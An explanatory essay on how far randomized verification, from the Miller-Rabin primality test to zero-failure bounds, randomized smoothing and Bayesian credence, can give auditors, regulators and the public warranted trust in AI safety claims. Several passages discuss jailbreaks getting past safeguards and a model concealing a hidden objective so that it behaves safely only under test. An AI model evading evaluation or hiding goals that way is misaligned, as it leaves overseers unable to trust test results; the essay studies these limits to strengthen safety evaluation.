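# Can a probabilistic verification give third parties warranted trust in an AI system?

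## What a randomized verification is and who is asked to trust it

A randomized verification tests a claim using random choices and has some probability of passing a false claim. Computer scientists have used such tests since the 1970s because checking a few items drawn at random often takes far less work than checking everything, and because mathematicians can sometimes calculate the chance of a wrong pass in advance. Similarly, people who test artificial intelligence (AI) try a model on a sample of inputs and draw conclusions about inputs they did not try.

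Suppose a developer reports that its new model passed a randomized safety test, in which a program drew 1,000 requests for help with weapons from a large pool and the model refused them all. A hospital that may buy the model, a regulator and a newspaper reader all read the report. None of them saw the draw, the requests or the answers, yet each must decide what to believe about the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises many tests, and readers depend on the company that sells the model for the results. Anthropic reports that the model gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly on illegal substances. It also reports that the model refused malicious computer-security tasks least often of the models compared, when tested without the extra safeguards that the company applies in production. Anthropic judges the risk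 of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low.

### The Miller-Rabin test

The best-understood randomized verification comes from arithmetic. Cryptographic software needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody can check a number of that size by trying every possible divisor. Gary Miller found a fast way to catch composite (non-prime) numbers in 1976, and Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, turned it into a randomized test. To test an odd number n, the tester proceeds as follows:

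1. Choose a number of rounds, k, and draw k numbers between 1 and n − 1 at random, each independently of the others.
2. Check whether any number drawn is a witness, meaning a single test item that shows the claim "n is prime" to be false.
3. Declare n composite on finding a witness, and prime on finding none.

The check in step 2 relies on two facts about primes. If n is prime and b is smaller than n, then b^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. And if n is prime, the only numbers below n whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. A number b that breaks either rule is a witness.

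For n = 91, we have n − 1 = 90 = 2 × 45. With b = 3, the power 3^45 leaves remainder 27 when divided by 91, and 27² = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1 leaves remainder 1. If 91 were prime, only a number with remainder 1 or 90 could have a square with remainder 1, so 3 is a witness that 91 is composite (it is 7 × 13). With b = 10, the power 10^45 leaves remainder 90, which is consistent with 91 being prime, so a tester who drew only 10 would wrongly pass 91.

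Such bad luck is uncommon because most candidates are witnesses. Rabin proved that when n is composite and larger than 4, at least 3/4 of the candidates are witnesses. For example, 91 has 72 witnesses among its 90 candidates. One random draw therefore misses with probability at most 1/4, and k independent draws all miss with probability at most 1/4^k. This bounds the test's soundness error, the largest probability that a false claim passes an honestly run test. With ten draws, the soundness error is below one in a million.

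The bound holds for each composite number separately, so no composite reliably passes as prime. For most composites the error is much smaller than the bound, as *Primality Testing Revisited*, a paper on the test's use in computer algebra, also notes. In Rabin's runs, the first or second number drawn was always a witness.

The answer "composite" is certain, barring a computing error, and anyone who receives the witness can repeat the check. The answer "prime" is less certain because it means only that the test found no witness. Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* illustrates this with an urn that holds either only white balls or more than three-quarters black ones. Someone draws k balls, putting each one back. A single black ball proves that the urn is not all white, while k white balls only make it very likely that it is. Philosophers call a passed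 test like this a "probabilistic proof", and since 1997 they have disputed what it entitles anyone to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* surveys the debate.

The reason to accept some uncertainty about a matter of arithmetic is that the randomized version takes much less computation. Miller's original version used no random choices, but its correctness depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, then an unproved conjecture. Levent Alpöge proved that hypothesis in November 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude, and Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the proof by machine in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Miller's version therefore now gives certainty too, but for a number of 1,024 binary digits (a little over 300 decimal digits), it may have to try about a million candidates, while the randomized version tries ten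 or twenty.

### From an error bound to a degree of belief

Fifty rounds of Rabin's primality test give an error bound of 1/2^100. This bound describes the procedure, which on average makes no more than one mistake in 2^100 applications. Rabin warned against concluding that a number that passes is prime with probability 1 − 1/2^100, since the number is either prime or not.

Someone who has to rely on one particular number needs a different quantity called credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) analyses the test in these terms. One technical worry is that the axioms of arithmetic already settle whether n is prime, so a perfectly logical reasoner would have no uncertainty to measure. Easwaran answers that mathematicians are in fact uncertain about large numbers and are not irrational for it, so some theory of partial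 belief has to apply to them.

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to revise credence in the light of evidence. It is simplest in the form of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a pass if the claim is true divided by the probability of a pass if it is false. A prime always passes the Miller-Rabin test, and a composite passes k rounds with probability at most 1/4^k, so the ratio is at least 4^k.

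Suppose someone draws an odd number of 1,024 binary digits at random. By the prime number theorem, about one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, and so about one in 355 of the odd ones. Before any testing, the odds are therefore about 354 to 1 against the number being prime. Passing ten rounds multiplies the odds that it is prime by at least 4^10, or 1,048,576. The odds are then at least about 2,960 to 1 in favour, so the chance that the number is composite is at most about 0.03%.

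Five rounds would have been too few. The soundness error would already be under 0.1%, but the ratio of 1,024 only just overcomes the starting odds, so the chance of a composite could still be as high as 26%. A few more rounds fix this because, as Easwaran observes, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds. Someone who started at a million to one against would need six more rounds than the ten above to be at least as confident.

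The starting odds of 354 to 1 apply to a number drawn at random. No theorem gives those odds for a number that a stranger hands over for his own reasons, and a reader of the developer's safety report is closer to that situation. The reader also has no counterpart to Rabin's 3/4 theorem, because nobody has proved that an unsafe model must fail on most requests, or on any fixed share of them.

### When trust is warranted

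*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in an AI model as believing that the model can keep to some "contract", meaning the behaviour the person relies on, and accepting vulnerability to what the model does. Under this definition, a person who sees no risk in relying on the model does not trust it. The contract has to be explicit, because a model may deserve trust to refuse requests about chemical weapons but not to give sound medical advice.

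Warrant is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, and a belief can be held, or even true, without it. According to Jacovi and colleagues, trust of this kind is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the model's ability to keep the contract would change the trust. Their example is a user who trusts a model because its screen design looks professional. A rich developer may well produce both a good design and a good model, so the user may never come to harm. But her trust is unwarranted even if the model performs well, because she would trust it just as much if someone made its predictions worse and left the screen alone.

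They also propose measuring this by recording how much people trust a model, secretly handicapping or improving it, and recording their trust again. The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) finds that other researchers also call for trust to rest on trustworthiness. Trust is therefore warranted when it rests on evidence that the system is trustworthy and the person would withdraw it if that evidence failed.

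The developer's 1,000 refusals illustrate the definition. Suppose the developer had instead built a model that complies with one in ten such requests. An honest random test would almost certainly have caught it, and an honest developer would have reported the failure. A reader who relies on the report for this reason has warranted trust, at least for requests like those in the pool. A reader who believes the report because he likes the company does not, since he would have believed it in either case. If the developer would have announced a pass whatever the result, the first reader's trust is unwarranted too, even though her reasoning is sound. The draw, the scoring and the report must all be reliable for a reader's trust to be warranted.

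Jacovi and colleagues call trust that comes from testing "extrinsic", meaning trust in the evaluation scheme. Ideally, they write, the scheme would guarantee that only a model capable of keeping the contract can pass. A randomized verification falls short of that guarantee even when it is run honestly, and its soundness error measures by how much. They allow that a layperson can rely on an expert's judgement instead of their own examination. Whether the expert deserves that role is then a question about trust between people, which can't be settled by examining the model.

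### Who is involved and what they can see

Five parties recur in such cases. The labels describe roles, and one organisation may fill two of them.

| Party | Role | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the system and often tests it too | The model's inner workings, its training data and all internal results |
| Tester | Draws the test items and runs them | The items, the draw and the model's outputs, often through access that the developer controls |
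| Auditor | Examines how the tester worked | The records and access that developer and tester grant, often in confidence |
| Regulator | Sets or enforces conditions on the system | Whatever the law lets it demand and whatever companies volunteer |
| Public | Buys, uses or lives alongside the system | Published reports and the behaviour of the released product |

A third party is anyone who is asked to rely on a verification but neither built the system nor ran the test. Auditors, regulators and members of the public normally fit that description, as does the hospital.

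Third parties can be limited to part of the evidence, or to a developer's account of it. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that researchers at METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reached findings consistent with one of Anthropic's own assessments. Readers of that card learn about METR's work from the developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions, which cover passages that company staff can read but the public cannot.

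Outside testers face limits too. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. When the firm Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, it found that an older model answered about 8% of the tasks in one of its indexes, so its scores reflected a blend of two models.

Rubinstein checked Alpöge's proof by compiling all 175,187 files and running a second, independently written checker over the statements on which the theorems depend. He found no errors and published his scripts. Someone who doubts the proof and has enough computing power can therefore repeat the work instead of taking his word for it, which readers of a safety report can rarely do.

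### Kinds of randomized verification

Most published safety evidence comes from sampled behaviour tests, in which a tester gives the model a selection of inputs and scores the outputs. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave attacks on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance of succeeding within one attempt, on a test of safeguards against chemical misuse. Gray Swan, a testing company, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, and scores models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Tests like these yield behavioural evidence, which comes only from a system's outputs. They are randomized verifications in the strict sense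 only if the tester selects the items by chance and can quantify the probability of a wrong pass, and a published failure rate alone does not show that either condition is met.

A proof of computation addresses a different worry, that the developer did not run the test it describes. The developer runs a program, such as one that scores a fixed model on fixed inputs, and supplies a mathematical proof along with the result. A verifier then makes a few random checks, which a false result is very unlikely to pass. Passing them shows that the stated program produced the stated output, but not that the program measured anything relevant to safety.

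In a random inspection, an inspector chooses at random which sites, training runs or log files to examine. If 5% of the files in a large log archive have been falsified, an inspector who opens 60 at random has about a 95% chance of opening at least one false one. The method works only if the inspected party cannot predict the choice or alter the files afterwards.

A third party who wants to judge any of these from outside needs to start with the claim itself, because random testing can support only some kinds of claim. The next questions are how much a pass justifies changing one's credence and whether behaviour in the test represents behaviour in use. Those questions need answers before it is worth asking whether the person who ran the test knows that the claim is true or can only assign it a high probability, and whether her warrant extends to people who did not run the test. The answer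 to that last question determines how much practical arrangements matter: who controlled the random choices, what record outsiders can check, and how to judge an auditor's word where they can check nothing. Depending on those arrangements, an auditor, a regulator and a member of the public may be entitled to different conclusions.

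## Stating a safety claim that random testing can support

Rabin's primality test works because his theorem guarantees that whenever a number is not prime, at least three-quarters of the candidates are witnesses against its primality. There is no such guarantee for the claim "this model never produces a dangerous output." The witnesses against that claim are the prompts that lead to such an output, and they might make up a tenth of all prompts or one in a trillion.

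If one prompt in a billion triggers the failure, a tester who draws a million prompts at random finds a trigger with probability 1 − (1 − 10^−9)^1,000,000, or about 0.1%, so the unsafe model passes 99.9% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule: a trigger with frequency ε takes 1/ε random queries to find on average, and ln(1/η)/ε queries to find with probability 1 − η. At one in a billion, a tester who wants a 95% chance of finding it needs about three billion queries. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered unpredictably and m queries find one with probability at most mε.

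Real tests are far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a billion queries would happen on most days of use but almost never in testing.

Jones and colleagues try to replace the missing theorem with a statistical regularity. They estimate how often the model would misbehave if asked each test query repeatedly, and find that the highest of these rates grow predictably as the number of queries rises. They fit a line to the ten highest values to forecast the risk in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are useful for planning, but they do not bound the risk, and they assume that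 test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

Even for a single prompt, the density of witnesses can be very uncertain. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) studied how likely a small Llama model, which picks its words partly at random, was to answer a fixed prompt harmfully. At one setting, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) found no harmful answer and could only put the probability below about 5%. A search with the same budget, guided towards harmful answers by the model's internal state, proved that the probability was at least 6 in 10 million. The upper limit is about 80,000 times the lower one.

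Failures also cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that on systematically varied school mathematics problems, a small set of inputs caused failures at disproportionately high rates. Rabin's theorem guarantees that witnesses are not confined to a small set, but a pool of test inputs for a language model may contain no witnesses if it happens to miss the cluster.

### Four kinds of safety claim

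How well random testing can support a safety claim depends on what counts as a witness against the claim and how common witnesses must be if the claim is false.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would count as a witness | Is the density of witnesses known? | What random testing can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" | The model never gives usable help with weapons | A prompt that obtains such help | No, it may be arbitrarily small | Refute the claim |
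| Failure rate | The model complies with fewer than 1% of the requests in a stated pool | A request with which it complies, under a rule that allows no failures | Yes, the claim itself sets the minimum | Support or refute the claim |
| Computation | This model scored 98% on this test | A step in the record of the run that breaks the program's rules | Only after re-encoding | Support the claim with a very small error |
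| Hidden property | The model has no concealed objective | An act that reveals the objective, if the model ever performs one | No, it may be zero throughout the test | Refute the claim if the model gives itself away |

One dangerous output refutes the claim that a system never produces them, but no number of harmless outputs can prove it. Searching for a dangerous output is a better way to refute the claim than sampling at random, as Nazeri and colleagues' result illustrates. The same asymmetry explains why Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence that a model has some capability, since one success is enough to show it.

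Random testing can support a failure-rate claim better than a "never" claim, because a false failure-rate claim means that failures are common enough for the test to find. "The model complies with fewer than 1% of the requests in this pool" is false only if the model complies with at least 1% of them. A single failure does not refute this claim, but the tester can still decide to pass only models that refuse every sampled request. A model that breaks the 1% bound then passes the developer's test of 1,000 random requests with probability at most 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. For a bound of 0.1%, the same test would have a soundness error of 37%, so a stricter bound requires more requests.

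The rate depends on both the model and the pool of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts. The estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading them as frequencies in actual use.

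Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made a failure-rate claim about ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They preregistered the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behaviour would reach about 0.003% of traffic (one response in 33,000) between 7 and 21 days after the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Their audit of real conversations found no new type. This result depends on their assumption that the audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. Their evidence for that assumption is one fairly common behaviour that the method would have caught in an earlier model. The result also doesn't cover business accounts, conversations with attached files and some other traffic.

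Before release, the same team tests a new model by using it to replay old conversations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

Seth and Sankarapu judge behavioural tests insufficient for hidden properties, because a model that conceals an objective during the test can produce the same record as a model without one. A larger sample does not help if none of the outputs the model would give under test reveal the objective.

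### Making errors easy to find

Computer scientists can test a claim about a computation with random checks by first rewriting the record of the computation so that any error affects most of it. Without this rewriting, the claim would be as hard to test as a "never" claim. The run that produced a score consists of an enormous number of small arithmetic steps, and if a dishonest developer altered only one, someone who checked a few at random would almost certainly miss it.

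The rewritten record is called a probabilistically checkable proof, a concept Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra defined in 1992. In Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Combine Two ‘Beautiful’ Proof Methods*, the computer scientist Tom Gur compares an error in an ordinary proof to a small dollop of jam on toast. Rewriting the proof spreads the jam evenly, so every bite contains some.

Polynomials can spread an error in one entry across many values. Two different polynomials of degree at most d take the same value at no more than d points. Suppose the record consists of 1,000 numbers. The prover (the party who wants to convince others) finds the polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through all of them and writes out its values at a million points, using arithmetic modulo a large prime. If someone changes one of the 1,000 numbers, the polynomial changes too. The new values match the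 old ones at 999 points at most, so they differ at more than 99.9% of the million points.

A complete proof needs more random checks to confirm that the values come from such a polynomial and that the numbers satisfy the program's rules. In the strongest versions, the verifier reads a fixed number of symbols, however long the proof is, and catches a false claim with probability at least 1/2. Twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to below one in a million. The prover must not be able to predict which symbols the verifier will read, or they could hide inconsistencies in the symbols that won't be read.

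The technique suits the claim "this model obtained this score on this test" because a full record of the run already proves it, and the prover only has to rewrite that record. A later section covers systems that do this in practice.

A claim that a model never does something has no such record to rewrite. Without some shortcut, a proof would have to cover the model's behaviour on every possible prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens. A probabilistically checkable proof takes little computation to check, but someone must first have a proof. Rewriting a record also doesn't change the model, so if one prompt in a billion triggers a failure, it will still do so afterwards. For concealed objectives, a proof also lacks a starting point, because there is no agreed mathematical definition of one.

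### Randomized smoothing

Random testing can support some "never" claims after all, if a theorem connects the inputs that the tester samples with those that she does not. Randomized smoothing provides such a theorem for claims of the form "no small change to this image will change the classifier's answer". It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image, add random noise to each and let the classifier label them all.
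2. Take the most common label as the answer. The classifier combined with this vote is called the smoothed classifier.
3. Calculate from the vote shares a radius, meaning a distance from the original image within which the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the radius as

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote and p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. The theorem holds because the noisy copies of two neighbouring images overlap heavily, so a small change to an image cannot change the winning label when its lead is large. The guarantee is subject to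 chance only because the tester estimates the vote shares from a sample.

A radius of 1.16 is small. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1, an attacker could reach this radius by changing every value by 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 255-step scale. Cullen and colleagues note that certified regions are often too small to rule out attacks that people cannot see.

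*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) nevertheless calls the method the state of the art in robustness certification, because it works on large networks of any design. Its main drawback is that it typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a rival method without random choices, also objects that smoothing certifies some inputs wrongly. It puts the usual rate below 0.1% and calls even that too high for security-critical uses. More sampling weakens this second objection, because when the vote is unanimous, doubling the number of samples squares the error rate, turning 0.1% into one in a million.

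*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) extends the method beyond images to a language model that detects attacks on computer networks. Accuracy under simulated attacks exceeded the certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The certificates therefore appear cautious, although the two figures count different sets of cases.

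The certificates have several limits. According to *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), they apply only to the smoothed predictor, so a company that deploys the original model without the vote cannot rely on them. Cullen and colleagues add that a certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may be wrong. A classifier that gave every image the same label would earn a certificate for each one. An attacker may also have altered the image before it was certified, or may rotate it, which the usual distance measures handle badly. Cullen and colleagues fear that users will take "certified" to mean secure.

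### Rewriting "the model is safe"

No test can disprove the claim "the model is safe" because nobody has said what would make it false. Seth and Sankarapu propose claims of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", so that a verifier can judge on her own test items whether the model did X. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a fuller example with hypothetical figures. A company would accept a stated version of a customer-service model for billing disputes only if testing showed, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contained a serious failure. The acceptance would lapse after a set time or a significant change.

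The developer in the running example could claim the following:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, version 2.1 of the model, with its current system prompt and filters, gives usable help in fewer than 1% of responses to requests drawn uniformly at random from the auditor's pool of 200,000 weapons requests. Two specialists score each response using a published guide.

The claim specifies the input distribution because results can depend heavily on it. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading tasks and 55.2% on another. Someone who drew 90% of their tasks from the first set and 10% from the second would see about 87% correct answers. With the proportions reversed, they would see about 59%. In a study Zhao cites, format changes that kept the meaning also shifted one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The pool should therefore include the different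 ways people phrase and format such requests.

A response fails if the specialists judge that it gives "usable help". In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues used a cruder criterion, counting any answer that contained a term from a short list as harmful. Anyone can repeat this check, but it flags harmless mentions and misses harmful answers that use none of the listed terms. The criterion also has to allow for a model that answers the same prompt differently each time. The claim above counts individual responses, whereas *BEAVER* (2025) calls a prompt risky if the probability of a bad answer exceeds a threshold, then estimates the share of risky prompts.

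The 1% bound needs a justification from outside the test. If the service received 100,000 such requests in six months, the claim could be true while the model gave usable help almost 1,000 times. A regulator might accept that for advice on picking locks but not for advice on nerve agents. Even with a stated bound, the evidence may be imprecise. *Lumos* (2025) tested each of ten requests with 50 random jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), and for one small model the certified lower and upper limits on the share of safe responses averaged 39% and 90%.

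The period ends early if the developer changes the system. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states a similar condition for its certificates, which hold only while the model's weights, its method of choosing words, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same. A developer who updates the model in March has to test again. The developer also has to test again if users start sharing a new jailbreak in March, because the requests no longer resemble the pool.

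Zhao treats reliability as separate from safety and security, and holds that a reliability figure can support a safety case only alongside an analysis of hazards and threats. The developer's rewritten claim is similarly limited, because it covers only one kind of misuse and only requests in the pool. The hospital's staff will mostly ask about patients, so the hospital needs another claim, with a pool of clinical questions and a failure criterion set by clinicians.

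## Calculating how much a passed test should change belief

Suppose a tester draws n requests at random, runs the test honestly and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. A clean run becomes less likely as p rises, and statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would have made it less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

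(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After zero failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

The developer's 1,000 refusals give a bound of 0.3%. A tester who ran 30,000 prompts without a failure could claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a model answering ten million queries a day would fail 1,000 times a day. The real number might be zero, but the test cannot rule out 1,000. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million clean prompts.

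### Confidence and probability

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Kalra and Paddock explain the difference in *Driving to Safety*, a study of driverless cars for the research organisation RAND. Before the test, the upper bound is a random quantity, and the method produces a bound above the true rate at least 95% of the time. After the test, the bound is a fixed number, and the true rate either lies below it or does not. Rabin's error bound likewise describes his procedure and not any particular number.

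The probability that a model is bad after passing a test with 95% confidence depends on how many of the tested models were bad to begin with. Suppose a regulator gives the 30,000-prompt test to 1,000 models, of which 100 are good and never fail, and 900 are bad and fail once in 10,000 queries on average. All 100 good models pass, and so do about 45 of the bad ones (5% of 900), so 31% of the 145 models that passed are bad. If 900 of the models had been good and 100 bad, only about 5 of the 905 that passed the same test would be bad, or 0.6%.

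Primality testing and AI verification differ in the prior, which is how confident we should be before the test. The prime number theorem gives a prior for whether a random number is prime, but no theorem gives one for an AI model.

One natural response to the lack of a prior is to start from ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what follows for an observer who begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After a period t₀ without failure, her probability that the system will survive a further period t is

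t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 30,000 clean prompts this observer gives even odds that the next 30,000 will be clean too. At ten million queries a day, the system receives 30,000 in a little over four minutes. She assigns a probability of 0.3% to a whole day without a failure.

With this prior, her credence that the rate is below 3/n is also 95%, so confidence and credence happen to coincide. But the prior is less neutral than it looks, because spreading credence evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 100% means being 99% sure, before any testing, that the model fails more than once in a hundred queries. Few people would believe that of a model that a developer has already trained to refuse.

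The regulator's example also assumed that good models never fail, which makes a clean run as informative as possible. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers the harder task of telling a model from one that fails half as often. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two models fail on 1% and 0.5% of prompts, a clean run of that length multiplies the odds in favour of the safer model by about 14. If they fail on 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

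Kaur also compares a clean run with a run with one failure, and finds that at a 1% failure rate the clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence. This figure is correct but easy to misread, because both results are evidence for the safer model. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is fewer than expected.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

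Engineers met this limit long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini discussed it for aircraft software, which was commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. The requirement is not excessive, since they calculate that at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. But an observer who starts from ignorance and wants a 50% chance that the software will run for another billion hours without failure must first see it run for a billion hours without failure.

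Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they estimated that a tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the wait to 114 years.

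Testing tends to expose the frequent faults first, so finding and repairing faults does not remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and they think only another long run without failures can give confidence that it has not. A developer who patches a model after each jailbreak faces both problems.

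In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. In this best case, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate is close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

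Language models are easier to test in one respect, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, in which a system receives one input a day in use but can process a test input in a tenth of a second. Such a system would need only 1.32 years of testing to reach their target. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the testing software works and whether the "oracle", the procedure that judges each output, is right. Running three million prompts may be affordable, but if a specialist took two minutes over each response, scoring them would take 100,000 hours.

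### Getting more from a test

A tester can learn more from each trial by choosing a test that safe models are much more likely to pass than unsafe ones. Kaur considers an attack that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a model withstands it once, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. The same increase would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the comparison between 0.1% and 0.05%. Withstanding an attack that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Published attack success rates cannot be used to tell these two attacks apart. The figures are Kaur's illustrations, and measuring them for a real attack would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

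Jones and colleagues instead forecast risk by extrapolating from the most dangerous test queries. In their method, a query can contribute information even if the model refused it the first time. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries elicits a harmful answer with probability 10^−4, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so with probability 10^−3. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 at 10,000 and about 1.69 at 100,000. It therefore forecasts that the most dangerous of 100,000 queries will elicit a harmful answer about once in 50 attempts.

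Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated queries. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because estimating the chance of any useful answer requires far more sampling. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a telltale keyword, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

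The longest extrapolation they checked was a factor of 1,000. They think the line would continue to the billions of queries a deployed model receives, but nobody has checked that, and the rarest failures may have causes that do not appear in the sample.

Conservative Bayesian methods address the missing prior by requiring only one or two credences that an observer can defend and using the worst case for everything she leaves open. Suppose an engineer is 50% sure, based on how the developer built the model, that it fails at most once in 100,000 queries. She wants to know whether it fails at most once in 10,000. In the worst case, the failure rate is either exactly 1 in 100,000 or just above 1 in 10,000, with 50% credence in each. The chance of 30,000 queries without a failure is 74% at the first rate and 5% at the second, so passing that test raises her credence in the claim from 50% to at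 least 94%. If she had started at 10%, it would rise to at least 62%.

The same test barely raises confidence when the claim is about rarer failures. If the claim is that the system fails at most once in a million prompts, and she is 50% sure that the rate is at most one in ten million, 30,000 clean prompts guarantee a credence of only 50.7% in the claim. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list by one of the researchers who reworked Kalra and Paddock's question around prior confidence, similarly argues that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

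The 3/n bound assumes the tester fixed n in advance, and sequential tests handle cases where she didn't. A tester who wants to show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1% can pass it after 299 clean prompts. If one of them fails, she might continue to 473, since a single failure in 473 supports the same bound. Each rule alone wrongly passes a model with a 1% failure rate 5% of the time. Applied one after the other, they wrongly pass it about 7.5% of the time, and with unlimited extensions she would eventually pass it.

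A sequential test avoids this with a running score that starts at 1:

1. After each harmless response, multiply the score by 0.995/0.99.
2. After each failure, halve it.
3. Pass the model if the score reaches 20.

The score is the likelihood ratio in favour of a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score does not grow on average, and a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that its probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check the score after every prompt and stop whenever she likes. This flexibility requires 595 clean prompts instead of 299, plus about 138 more for each failure.

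### What counts as one trial

In all these calculations, n is the number of independent trials, which may be much smaller than the number of responses in a report. Suppose the 30,000 clean prompts are 1,500 scenarios, each phrased in 20 ways. If the phrasings of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the tester has 1,500 trials and the bound is 1 in 500. If the phrasings are fully independent, the bound is 1 in 10,000. The correct bound is somewhere between these two, and the tester cannot tell where from the clean result alone.

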